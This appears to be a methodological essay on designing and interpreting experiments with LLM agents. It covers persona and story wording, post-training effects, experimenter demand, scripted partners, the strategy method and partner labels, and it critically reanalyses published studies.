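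The persona factor also changes two things at once. Agents without a persona were told that they were players in a strategic game and should choose "based on the payoff information provided". Agents with a persona had no such instruction. When the payoffs were hidden, the instruction had little to refer to, which could produce an interaction between persona and payoff visibility even if personas themselves had no effect. Making the instruction a separate factor would distinguish its effect from that of the persona. One of the seven persona wordings tested does tell agents to maximize their payoffs, but the researchers report results for those wordings as the average number of different outcomes per scenario (between 2.2 and 2.4), which doesn't separate the two effects.

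### One base model, four kinds of training

Model identity can itself be split into factors. Developers first train a *base model* on a large body of text, then turn it into an assistant or a reasoner through *post-training*. People assembling a panel of AI judges or debaters often pick one model from each family, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and expect the family label to predict how differently the models behave. Zhang and colleagues tested this by holding the base model fixed and varying the post-training.

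They used four models built on Llama-3.1-8B. One was Meta's own Instruct version. Two came from the Tülu 3 project and differ in their final training method (DPO or RLVR). The last was R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on the output of a reasoning model. Every exchange began with a Moltbook post. One model replied to the post, and another replied to that reply. All 16 ordered pairings responded to the same 100,000 posts, for 1.6 million exchanges in total. The table shows how often, in percent, the last paragraph of the second reply contained a hedging phrase:

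| Responder | Replying to Instruct | Replying to Tülu-DPO | Replying to Tülu-RLVR | Replying to R1-Distill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 40 | 34 | 35 | 40 | 37 |
| Tülu-DPO | 28 | 21 | 24 | 20 | 23 |
| Tülu-RLVR | 29 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 24 |
| R1-Distill | 20 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 22 |

The four models share a base, so differences between the rows must come from post-training. Instruct hedges more than the other three with every partner, so this main effect is worth reporting.

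Zhang and colleagues' main result is that R1-Distill's hedging varies by 18 points depending on which partner it replies to, while the largest hedging gap they found between model families was 7.5 points. They conclude from this that post-training shapes conversation more than model family does.

But the 18 points come almost entirely from pairing R1-Distill with itself. The row and column averages predict a rate of 24% for that pairing, and the actual rate is 34%, a pair effect of +10. With the other three partners, R1-Distill stays between 16% and 20%. Without R1-Distill, the largest shift between partners is 8 points, about the same as the shift between families. The comparison was also uneven, because the models representing the families were all ordinary instruction-tuned assistants of similar size, while the post-training factor included a reasoning model.

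A test on a Qwen base weakens the conclusion further. DeepSeek also made an R1-Distill version of Qwen, which hedged 19% to 20% of the time whether it replied to itself or to the standard Qwen assistant. The same kind of post-training was associated with an 18-point shift on one base and a 1-point shift on another. This looks like an interaction between base and post-training, although the hedging detector was less reliable on Qwen's text.

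The hedging detector was also not very reliable on Llama's text. It searches for 18 phrases, and its agreement with an AI judge was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hedging phrase appeared in 93% of R1-Distill's full replies, which include its reasoning, but in only 22% of its last paragraphs. Replies were capped at 300 tokens (about 200 words), so some of those last paragraphs may be reasoning that the cap cut short. Still, the partner effect was not limited to models run without instructions, since R1-Distill's hedging varied by 15 points between partners under the skeptic persona.

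The results support the narrower claim that one unusual kind of post-training can outweigh model family. Zhang and colleagues also found this when they scored how much the members of three-model panels differed in their use of surface phrases. A panel drawn from three families scored 0.034. A panel of three Llama-based models that included R1-Distill scored 0.251, but replacing R1-Distill with Tülu-RLVR lowered the score to 0.005.

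### Project Deal as a factorial experiment

In *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. The seller's model, the buyer's model and the users' instructions all varied, but Anthropic randomly assigned only the models, and only in two of the markets. Employees physically exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

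People completed an estimated 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, based on comparing each person with themselves across the two mixed markets. Each person had the same belongings in both markets, so differences in how desirable those belongings were can't bias the estimate. In regressions on all 782 deals, the estimated price advantage was $2.68 for an Opus seller and $2.45 for an Opus buyer. People hardly noticed the difference, giving Opus and Haiku deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

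Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the users' negotiating instructions. This is plausible for prices, because aggressive sellers' higher prices mostly reflected higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is weaker for the chance of selling an item at all. Opus raised it by 6.6 percentage points and aggressive instructions by 5.2, and neither effect was significant. The comparison is also between a factor that was randomized and one that users chose. Because models were randomly assigned, Anthropic could at least check for an interaction by testing whether Opus helped aggressive users more than friendly ones.

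All four pairings of seller and buyer occurred in the mixed markets, with these average prices:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | $19.69 | $18.84 |
| Opus sells | $24.18 | $18.63 |

If the averages are taken at face value, sellers with Opus rather than Haiku earned $4.49 more against Haiku buyers and no more against Opus buyers. That would be an interaction of $4.70, and it would mean that switching to Opus earns a seller more only while some buyers still use Haiku. But the goods differed between cells, and Opus sellers may have sold their more expensive items to Haiku buyers. Adding an interaction term to Anthropic's regression, which compares sales of the same item, would test for the interaction better than these averages do.

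Giving everyone Opus would not give each Haiku user the advantage that Opus users had in the mixed markets, because that was mostly an advantage over people with Haiku. When a seller and a buyer both switch from Haiku to Opus, the regression predicts that the seller's switch raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents.

A sale normally leaves both sides better off, so the extra deals could be a real gain, unless Haiku agents would otherwise have made them. If a market had room for only 100 sales however well the agents negotiated, Opus sellers might make 60 and Haiku sellers 40, but upgrading everyone to Opus would still produce 100.

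Only a comparison of whole markets can distinguish these possibilities. The two all-Opus markets closed 418 deals and the two mixed ones closed 364, or 27 fewer per market. This difference is consistent with a real gain, but it could easily be chance, because the two all-Opus markets differed from each other by 46 deals (186 and 232). Employees could watch one market of each kind on Slack but not the other, so there was only one market for each combination of visibility and model mix. Estimating the gain from upgrading everyone would require several all-Opus markets and several all-Haiku ones, and Anthropic ran no all-Haiku market.

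## Personas and stories as treatments written in words

An evaluator sets a two-valued factor such as "neutral or aggressive persona" by editing text, and a model can respond to any part of that text. A placebo pill can match the real one in everything except the active ingredient, but an evaluator cannot remove the aggression from a sentence without changing other parts of its meaning.

### What one sentence changes

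In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 personas for a repeated game in which two players each choose to split a prize or steal it. One is Beatriz Ferreira, 21, who believes the best in people and forgives easily. Another is João Ribeiro, 33, who is unemployed, in debt and thinks of himself first. If João steals more often than Beatriz, the cause could be his debt, his age, his sex, or the statement that he thinks of himself first, which is close to an instruction to steal.

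A *compound treatment* changes several things at once. For example, an evaluator might replace "You are a fair-minded trader" with "You are a ruthless trader". The new sentence implies a different goal. It may also imply more skill, a curter tone and a market full of other ruthless traders, and the model may take it as a hint about what the experimenter hopes to see. Interaction makes the effects of these changes harder to tell apart. A curt message can provoke an angry reply from the partner, and the agent's reaction to that reply then looks like its own aggression.

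A company that only wants to know whether to deploy one particular prompt needs only the effect of the whole text, which it can measure by randomly assigning the text to runs. That measurement isn't enough to conclude that *aggression* raised the price, or that another aggressive prompt would do the same.

Leon and colleagues sorted their personas into five personality types and found that the "analytical" ones were more likely to exploit their partner. Only two personas were of that type, a rational, emotionally detached woman and a man who loves risk. Each persona played one game per model at each of two randomness settings, so the finding is based on 16 games played by two characters. More games with the same two would not show how other analytical characters behave.

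### Details the prompt leaves out

Changing one stated detail can also change what a model assumes about unstated ones. Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this with 40 grocery products in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at a product, varied the price from zero to twice the regular price, and had the model fill in blanks about the rest of the scene. At higher prices, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiration date.

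In real shops, the current price and what a customer paid last month are related. But a price that an experimenter picks at random can't change what the customer paid last month. When Gui and Toubia asked simulated customers about purchases, they bought more as the price rose from zero, then less as it rose further. About 1,000 people who took a similar survey bought less as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia trace the error to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $6" fits two questions:

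- P(purchase | do(price = 6)): how often would customers buy if someone set the price to $6?
- P(purchase | price = 6): how often do customers buy in situations where the price happens to be $6?

The answers differ because situations with high prices differ from others in many ways. A model that treats both questions alike must get one wrong, however capable it is. Personas raise the same problem, because a model told it is a ruthless trader may answer as if it were in the kind of place where ruthless traders work.

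One remedy is to state more of the details, but the model may treat whatever the prompt mentions as important. Adding demographic information improved the simulated demand curve without fully correcting it. Stating the price of Coca-Cola's competitor produced a new distortion, because the simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor, while real shoppers often don't check the other price. In another test, as Gui and Toubia increased the number of stated traits from 14 to 30, the error fell and then rose.

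Their preferred remedy is to tell the model how the experiment was designed. The revised prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer didn't know this. This reduced errors by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. Training the model on the survey data helped much more, cutting the error to 13 points without revealing the design and to 11 points when the design was revealed.

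Besides adding an explanation, the revised prompt changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so it is itself a compound treatment. Testing the role and the explanation separately would show which of them helped. Also, Gui and Toubia want to predict people, and success with groceries may not carry over to other human behavior. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) criticizes researchers for generalizing in this way from partial replications.

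The remedy has a further drawback for evaluators, who are studying the agent's own behavior. An agent that knows it is in an experiment may behave differently from one at work. The fill-in-the-blank test is more useful to them. An evaluator can give a model each persona and ask, in separate runs, how experienced its partner is or how much money is at stake. If the answers differ between personas, the personas changed more than the evaluator intended.

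### Neutral wording and the name of the game

Economists who study people usually handle this problem by removing as much context as they can. Participants become "Player A" and "Player B" and choose between "X" and "Y", so that only the payoffs give them a reason to prefer one option. Alekseev, Charness and Gneezy (2016) credit this approach to Vernon Smith and describe it as the field's gold standard.

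*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) is the best-known demonstration that wording affects what people do. In it, 48 male Stanford students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and half the "Community Game", with identical payoffs. About a third of players cooperated under the first name and about two thirds under the second. Dormitory advisers who knew the students could not predict who would cooperate. A second experiment, with Israeli pilot trainees and Hebrew names for the game, also found an effect.

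The game's name might change what players want or what they expect from each other. Most people are more willing to cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reviews the proposal that expectations come first. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) supports this proposal. In a game where one player moved before the other, contributions were surprisingly higher under the Wall Street name, and the difference disappeared after controlling for players' beliefs. So the direction of a name's effect can depend on the rules of the game.

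In experiments on agents, both sides usually read the same description. If two agents cooperate more in a "Community Game", each may have become more cooperative, or each may expect more cooperation from its partner. Showing agents their partner's move before they choose, under each of the two names, would remove most of the guessing about what the partner will do.

### The same decisions in different stories

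In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (July 2026), Wang, Lester and Srivastava applied the idea behind the Wall Street Game to a longer task. They built three investigation games with the same stages, kinds of action and limits. In one, the agent is a student tracing a disease outbreak on a tropical island; in another, an engineer fixing a computer fault; and in the third, a detective solving a diamond theft. At each turn, the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location.

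The researchers crossed the three stories with ten personas and three models, and ran each combination 21 times (seven scenarios with three trials each), for 1,890 sessions. Each persona described a learning style, such as "methodical and thorough", in about 80 words, and the wording stayed the same across stories.

Story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variance in how much the agents read, talked and tested as persona did. All three models talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the mystery. Talking made up 29% of GPT-4o's actions in the disease story and 6% in the computer story. These habits often didn't help. In two of the three models, agents that talked more in the disease story solved it less often.

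Within a story, success rates still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona, but a persona's effect rarely carried over to another story. A classifier that had learned to recognize the ten personas in one story identified them correctly 10.4% of the time in another, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Those ratios partly reflect the levels chosen, since the personas were deliberately mild and the stories were very different from each other. When the researchers replaced the personas with orders to spend at least 60% of actions on one activity, the agents did much more of it in eight of nine cases, although compliance still varied between stories. There is only one disease story and one computer story, so the results can't show that medical settings in general make agents talkative. A fourth story, set in a kitchen, was a modest test of the wider theory. The researchers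 predicted that agents would talk more there than the average for the first three stories, and the agents did (21% against 18%).

The games also differed in the number of characters to talk to. The computer story had five and the others had seven, but that could hardly account for a fivefold difference in talking.

One of their follow-up experiments suggests that neutral wording may not remove these habits. The researchers replaced the verbs "read", "talk", "test" and "move" with meaningless codes. This should have weakened the habits if the verbs were steering the agents, but none of the three became weaker. Talking in the disease story rose from 31% to 52% of GPT-4o's actions, though the size of the increase is uncertain because only 21 sessions used the codes. A model may rely more on the remaining context when some of it is removed.

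Wang, Lester and Srivastava also argue that a persona carries over between stories when it names concrete actions. When they rewrote a persona that "prefers learning through conversation" in abstract language, its consistency across stories, measured as a correlation, fell by 95%. However, that was a drop from only 0.22 to 0.01, and shuffling the persona labels at random produced values of 0.33 or more in 5% of cases. The rewrite also changed more than the researchers intended, because a persona that "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making" is harder to understand as well as more abstract. A second persona, whose consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.37, gives better evidence.

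### Controls for a treatment made of words

**Several wordings of each persona.** If an evaluator has only one text for "aggressive", any quirk of that text becomes part of the estimated effect. The solution is to write several versions and treat them as a sample of the ways someone might express the idea. With *k* wordings and *n* runs of each, the standard error of a persona's average is

√(w²/k + s²/(k·n))

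where *w* is the standard deviation between wordings and *s* is the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. Suppose that *w* is 10 points and *s* is 20. A hundred runs of one wording give a standard error of 10.2 points, and no number of extra runs can bring it below 10. Ten runs of each of ten wordings cost the same and give 3.7.

The value of *w* can be large even when the changes look trivial. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from two tests of social bias. They created 22 formats by varying how the prompt listed the answer choices and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons, and ran each format five times. For the median combination of model and question category, format explained between 54% and 91% of the variance, depending on which of four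 scores they used.

With five runs each, 22 formats would explain about 19% by chance alone, so the effect is real. But these percentages compare format only with random variation between runs of the same model on the same category, so they don't show that format matters more than the choice of model. Changes in the models' ranking are more worrying for an evaluator, and in some categories models moved through the full range of ranks as the format changed. Another headline result, a 57-fold difference between one model's most and least biased scores, is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

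Tang and colleagues propose observing agents in conversation instead of scoring their answers. Their MAC-Fairness framework pairs an agent with a demographic identity and one without, and counts how often each adopts the other's answer after they disagree. Across 8 million transcripts, they found patterns specific to each model that recurred on different sets of questions. Because both agents in a conversation ran on the same model, each pattern reflects both how readily the model changes its answer and how persuasive its copies are.

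**Placebo personas.** Comparing an agent that has a persona with one that has none tests the effect of the persona's content together with the effect of having any persona at all. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2026) provides data that separate the two. Two agents held different answers to a hard science question, or different views on a disputed claim. The researchers wrote the opening replies in advance and changed only the persona, such as "woman" or "Asian". They measured how often an agent without a persona adopted the other's view, which they call trustworthiness, and how often the agent with the persona kept its own view, which they call insistence. Trustworthiness resembles a partner effect in the social relations model, and insistence resembles an actor effect.

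Fixing the opening replies was a good choice, because otherwise a persona could win arguments by producing better replies. Each persona also started with the right answer as often as with the wrong one. On average, the most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 percentage points, and the most and least insistent by 4.7. Agents with male or white personas were less trusted. The smaller gaps, such as 1.3 points between genders for GPT-4o on science questions, may be due to chance, since the largest and smallest of several noisy measurements always differ somewhat.

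On science questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's insistence with a racial persona differed from its insistence with no persona by 13.7 points on average, but the four racial personas differed from each other by at most 6.4 points. All four must therefore have shifted its insistence in the same direction. Someone who compared only the "Asian" persona with no persona would probably have attributed the change to race, when it mostly came from adding a persona.

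Li and colleagues' persona prompt also told the agent that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". That instruction alone might make an agent less confident on a hard physics question. A placebo would keep that sentence and the length of the prompt but give the persona an irrelevant detail, such as living in a flat with a blue door. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's no-persona prompt was not a placebo in this sense, and it included an extra instruction about payoffs.

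**Manipulation checks.** If a persona has no effect on cooperation, either the trait doesn't matter or the model ignored the persona. A *manipulation check* distinguishes these by measuring the trait separately from the main outcome. *MafiaPersona* shows why one check may not be enough. Seven agents played Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, under rules that put agents at a disadvantage if they revealed a trait. An anxious persona made agents sound 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations more nervous in all five model families tested. But two methods for identifying an agent's persona from among five agreed only 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Strong anxiety still showed despite the pressure to hide it, but other personas might not.

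In some cases, traits were missing from the agents' messages but visible in their written reasoning, so anyone checking only the messages would have concluded that those personas had failed. A check should also cover traits the persona isn't supposed to change. If an aggressive persona also makes an agent worse at arithmetic, its bad deals may have little to do with aggression.

In the investigation games, the persona "confident and decisive" had a consistency across stories of 0.73 with a Llama model and −0.15 with GPT-OSS. Testing every wording of every persona on every model shows whether an effect comes from the persona itself or from how one model responds to one wording.

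### When the model knows the experiment

Language models are trained on descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and many other famous experiments, including how people behaved in them. A model that reproduces the textbook result may have the tendency the experiment is meant to measure, or it may be producing the behavior expected of a participant.

A benchmark released in August 2026 tries to separate these explanations. It reruns five classic psychology experiments in two versions, one from the textbook and one with the same structure but invented content. In half the runs the prompt names the experiment, and in the other half it presents the task as routine work. Each combination was run with an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona and no persona.

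In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which line matches another after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third of them go along with the group. The table shows how often models without a persona did so, in percent:

| Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Altered, unnamed | Altered, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
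| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 |

An evaluator would call gpt-oss-120B highly conformist if the prompt named the experiment and completely independent if it didn't. The familiar task alone did not make the model conform. The name may have reminded the model of Asch's results, but the prompt called the task a "conformity experiment", so the model may instead have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction. Giving the task the name of a different experiment would help distinguish these explanations.

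With the agreeable persona and the experiment named, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time in the textbook version and 4% in the version with altered content. This looks like memory of a particular experiment rather than a general readiness to conform. In named versions of another classic test, on whether people gamble more when choices are worded as losses, gpt-oss-120B's response was instead stronger with invented content. Memory of the published figures can't easily explain that, but a general idea of how such experiments turn out could.

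Most games in multi-agent evaluations are at least as famous as Asch's line experiment. The same two-by-two design would work for them. It could use an unnamed game about, for example, two firms sharing a water source, with payoffs that differ from the textbook numbers but keep the same order.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call an *experimenter demand effect*. Personas invite this effect, because one of the most obvious reasons to tell an agent that it is ruthless is to see it behave ruthlessly.

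Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed measuring how much such guesses could matter by creating them on purpose. Some participants read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more of something, and others read that the researchers expected them to do less. If these hints are at least as strong as any already in the instructions, the behavior without demand effects lies between the two results. Across 11 standard tasks, the two results differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that demand effects in people are usually modest.

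The method extends to differences between personas. Suppose agents with a friendly persona cooperate 60% of the time after a hint to cooperate less and 70% after a hint to cooperate more, while agents with an aggressive persona cooperate 35% and 45% of the time after the same hints. The effect of persona is then at least 60 − 45 = 15 points and at most 70 − 35 = 35 points, so there is a difference even in the worst case.

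Developers train language models to follow instructions, so hints may change their behavior much more than they change people's. If a hint can take cooperation from near zero to near 100%, the bounds will be too wide to be useful, although the evaluator would at least learn that the original result could be a demand effect. A milder hint would narrow the bounds, but if it is weaker than the hint in the persona, the bounds could exclude the true value.

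Avoiding demand effects is also one of the principles behind *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which offers eight tactics for running economic experiments on models. Three concern randomness settings, sample size and reporting invalid answers. The other five concern wording, and the researchers tested these on four models. They measured "rationality", meaning how consistent a model's choices were across 25 budgets, and decisions in games such as dividing money with a stranger.

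| Tactic | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Leave out personas unless the research question needs them | Personas significantly changed 36% of game decisions but never changed rationality |
| Describe payments as for human participants | Leaving out hypothetical payments made no substantial difference to rationality |
| Give examples and test comprehension | Examples affected rationality in choices about sharing but not in choices about risk |
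| Ask questions one at a time in a continuing conversation | Asking all 25 at once made the two small models less consistent but had little effect on the two large ones |
| Let the model answer freely | Multiple-choice answers significantly changed 55% of game decisions |

The persona and multiple-choice results show that neither is a harmless detail, but they are less useful for judging which matters more. The 55% figure comes from only 20 comparisons, and its difference from 36% could be chance. Both figures also measure how often changes were statistically significant, not how large they were. GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in all 100 of its ordinary money-dividing games, so even a tiny change would have been easy to detect.

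The first tactic is sound when personas are not the subject of the experiment, but a prompt without a persona is not neutral in the economists' sense. The model still has the helpful-assistant character its developer gave it, and agents in real markets usually have further instructions. The tests also involved single decisions by single agents, so they don't show how the effects of a wording change spread once a partner replies.

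It is also unclear how much of this sensitivity is specific to models. Gai (2026), one of the researchers, registered two experiments in July 2026 that test some of the same variations on 500 people, including whether they answer freely or choose from a list of 21 options.

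## Separating who a partner is, what it does and what it is said to be

A partner can influence an agent through its *label* (how the prompt describes it), its *conduct* (the moves it makes) and its *style* (recognizable habits of wording). A prompt may describe the partner as "another AI agent", GPT-4o or a copy of the agent itself, and this can change the agent's behavior before the partner has done anything. The agent sees the partner's conduct and style once the two start to interact.

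An evaluator who replaces one partner model with another changes the partner's conduct and style together, and also its label if the prompt names it. The partner effects in a round robin combine all of these. Hiding a model's name might protect it from an agent that cheats it because of the name, but won't protect it from an agent that cheats it because it gives in easily.

### Scripted partners

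The usual way to control a partner's conduct is to replace the partner with a simple program. Affonso argues that fixed strategies remove the confounding that comes from opponents adapting, because every model faces identical opponent behavior. This holds for only three of Affonso's 13 strategies for cooperation games: always cooperate, always defect and random (whose moves are the same on average). The other ten, including tit-for-tat, react to the model's moves, so different models end up with different histories.

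One of the ten is *grim trigger*, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. Suppose two models each play ten rounds against it. Both start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move, except that the second model defects once in round 2. The first model's partner always cooperates, so the model cooperates 100% of the time. The second model's partner cooperates for two rounds and defects for eight, and the model cooperates 20% of the time. The 80-point gap is a real effect of which model plays against this script, but it doesn't show that the models responded differently to the same treatment, because the script's reaction to the round 2 defection led to the second model's other seven defections.

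Comparing how models respond to the same last move, as Affonso's response rates do, removes part of this problem. Playing the same fixed list of moves against every model removes all of it but changes the game. Defecting scores higher than cooperating in every round against a partner that never reacts, so a model that defects may be selfish or may just be adapting to a partner its moves can't influence.

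An evaluator can also change the partner's script mid-match while keeping the label and everything else about the partner the same. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models detected such switches and responded within a few rounds, so a partner's conduct alone can evidently change a model's behavior.

Results against scripts don't always carry over to live partners. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how changing a persona's format affected cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played against four scripts (tit-for-tat, random, always cooperate and always defect) and against a copy of itself, 30 times per condition. Rewriting GPT-5.2's plain persona in a more descriptive form shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripts and by 75 points against the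 copy. The shift was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 29 points), but 9 points smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Ye and colleagues describe the increase as amplification through interaction. But the two copies had matching setups, so the new format changed the partner's prompt as well as the agent's. Under the formula for groups of copies, m = a / (1 − b), a 27-point change in each agent's own tendency grows to 75 points if each agent's behavior shifts by 64% of any change in its partner's. Pairing an agent using the new format with a partner using the old one would show how much of the 75 points depends on changing both.

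### A response to every possible move

A live match shows an agent's responses only to the moves that come up. In the *strategy method*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, subjects state in advance what they would do after each move the others might make. In Selten's version, subjects first played the game live, then wrote complete strategies and revised them as the experiment went on. Most later studies ask only for a list of conditional choices.

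The strategy method is efficient when some moves are rare. In one game from 2002, the first player could end the game or pass the decision to a partner, and only 5 of 66 passed it. The strategy method yielded 66 partner decisions, whereas live play would have yielded 5.

It also separates what people are willing to do from what they expect of others. Write a person's contribution to a shared fund as

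c = f(e)

where *e* is what the person expects the others to give and *f* is how the person responds to it. Someone who gives nothing may be selfish, so that *f* is zero whatever the others do, or may be happy to match the others but expect them to give nothing. A single live contribution can't distinguish these two people. Asking for *f* directly can.

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured how much 44 students in Zurich would contribute in response to different contributions from others. Each member of a four-person group had 20 tokens to keep or put into a project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing a token left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but the group as a whole better off. Students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table with 21 rows, stating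 how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

In each group, a die roll determined which member's table would count, and the other three members' ordinary contributions determined which row applied. Any entry could therefore cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

| Type | Students | Entries in the table | Average ordinary contribution |
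|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 | Rise with the others' average | 8.4 |
| Free riders | 13 | Zero in every row | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | Rise until the others give about 10, then fall | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 | No common pattern | 12.7 |

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, but most of these cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, and only 12% of their entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues use this to explain why contributions usually decline when people play such games repeatedly. If everyone gives slightly less than the others gave last time, contributions fall every round even if nobody's preferences change.

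The tables don't fully explain the ordinary contributions. Free riders would give nothing in response to any contribution, yet they put in 2 tokens on average when they had to decide first. Perhaps some of them hoped to encourage the member whose table counted.

People may also act differently when a situation is real than when they imagine it. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviewed 29 comparisons of live responses with the strategy method, in which people choose in advance how they would respond to each possible move. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine were mixed. Punishment differed most. In one experiment, 42% of people paid a small cost to punish a selfish partner when they had just seen the selfish move, but nobody chose to do so in advance.

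Treatment effects differed less between the strategy method and live play than levels of behavior did. In an experiment by Brandts and Charness, people punished an unfavorable move about twice as often under both methods if the other player had lied about it, but punishment rates were about twice as high in live play. Brandts and Charness found no case in which a treatment effect appeared under the strategy method but not in live play. An evaluator can therefore trust a strategy-method result such as "this persona makes the agent more forgiving" more than one such as "this agent retaliates 10% of the time".

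### The strategy method with a model

The method is easy to run on a model. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the same payoffs as the Zurich experiment with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. Teo told each model that the others had given an average of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 tokens, and recorded its contribution 20 times at each level. For each one-token rise in the others' average, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) gave on average 0.12 to 0.23 more tokens, depending on the randomness setting, and the largest (32 billion) gave 0.47 to 0.70 more. Teo puts the increase for human conditional cooperators at 0.5 to 0.7. The middle model gave 0.25 to 0.34 more, with standard errors of about 0.17, so it may not differ from the smallest.

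In repeated play, human contributions in the data Teo used for comparison fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions generally stayed flat or rose slightly. Teo concludes that the models don't update their responses as a game goes on. The slope alone doesn't establish this, because agents that respond to each other every round can also produce a slowly rising line. Suppose each agent in a group of copies gives 5 tokens plus 0.6 times what the others gave last round. If they start at 10 tokens, they give 11 in the next round, then 11.6, and approach 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5. To test Teo's conclusion, researchers would need the model's whole response table, including what it gives when the others give nothing, and would have to compare the contributions predicted from that table with those in live play.

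A student who fills in 21 rows side by side may feel that the numbers should rise. With a model, an evaluator can avoid this effect by asking about each row in a separate run.

A complete table is practical only for short games. By the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) avoids this problem by turning each model's written strategy into a program, as Willis and Leibo later did. The programs played 1,000-round matches against each other. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, which shows how a strategy responds to accidental moves that two cooperative programs would never make on their own. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* applies the same protocol to four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

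An evaluator can check whether a model follows its own program by having it play the same opponents move by move and counting how often its choice matches the program's. Given the human evidence, the moves after a betrayal are the most important to check.

### What the agent hears about its partner

Testing the effect of a label means changing the partner's description while keeping the partner the same. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) did this with a 20-round game in which GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3 235B. Each player had 10 points per round, and each received 0.8 points for every point in the shared pool. In half the games, the prompt described each model's opponent as "another AI agent". In the other half, it falsely gave the model's own name as the opponent's.

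The prompts also told each model to prioritize collective welfare, to prioritize its own payoff, or neither. Long and Teplica ran all nine combinations 100 times with each label, then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. This table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when the prompt gave its own name as the opponent's:

| Model | Both "collective", original prompts | Both "collective", reworded | Both "selfish", original prompts | Both "selfish", reworded |
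|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, the label clearly mattered. Every model except Llama 4 showed a gap of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before any model had seen its partner act. Differences in later rounds are harder to interpret, because both players had the false label and each was also reacting to the other's changed contributions.

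After rewording, the average size of the differences across all nine combinations and four models fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and 14 of the 36 changed sign, though Long and Teplica describe the differences as slightly less pronounced. The second version also left out the reminder in each round of who the opponent was and the request for the models' reasoning, so any of these changes might be responsible. Claude Sonnet 4's output occasionally included complaints about the reminders, describing them as "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing", which suggests that they worked partly as a hint from the experimenter.

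The label also changes two things at once. Calling the partner "GPT-4o" instead of "another AI agent" names a specific model, and that model is the one reading the label. Adding a condition that names a third model would separate the effect of seeing a model's name from the effect of seeing one's own name.

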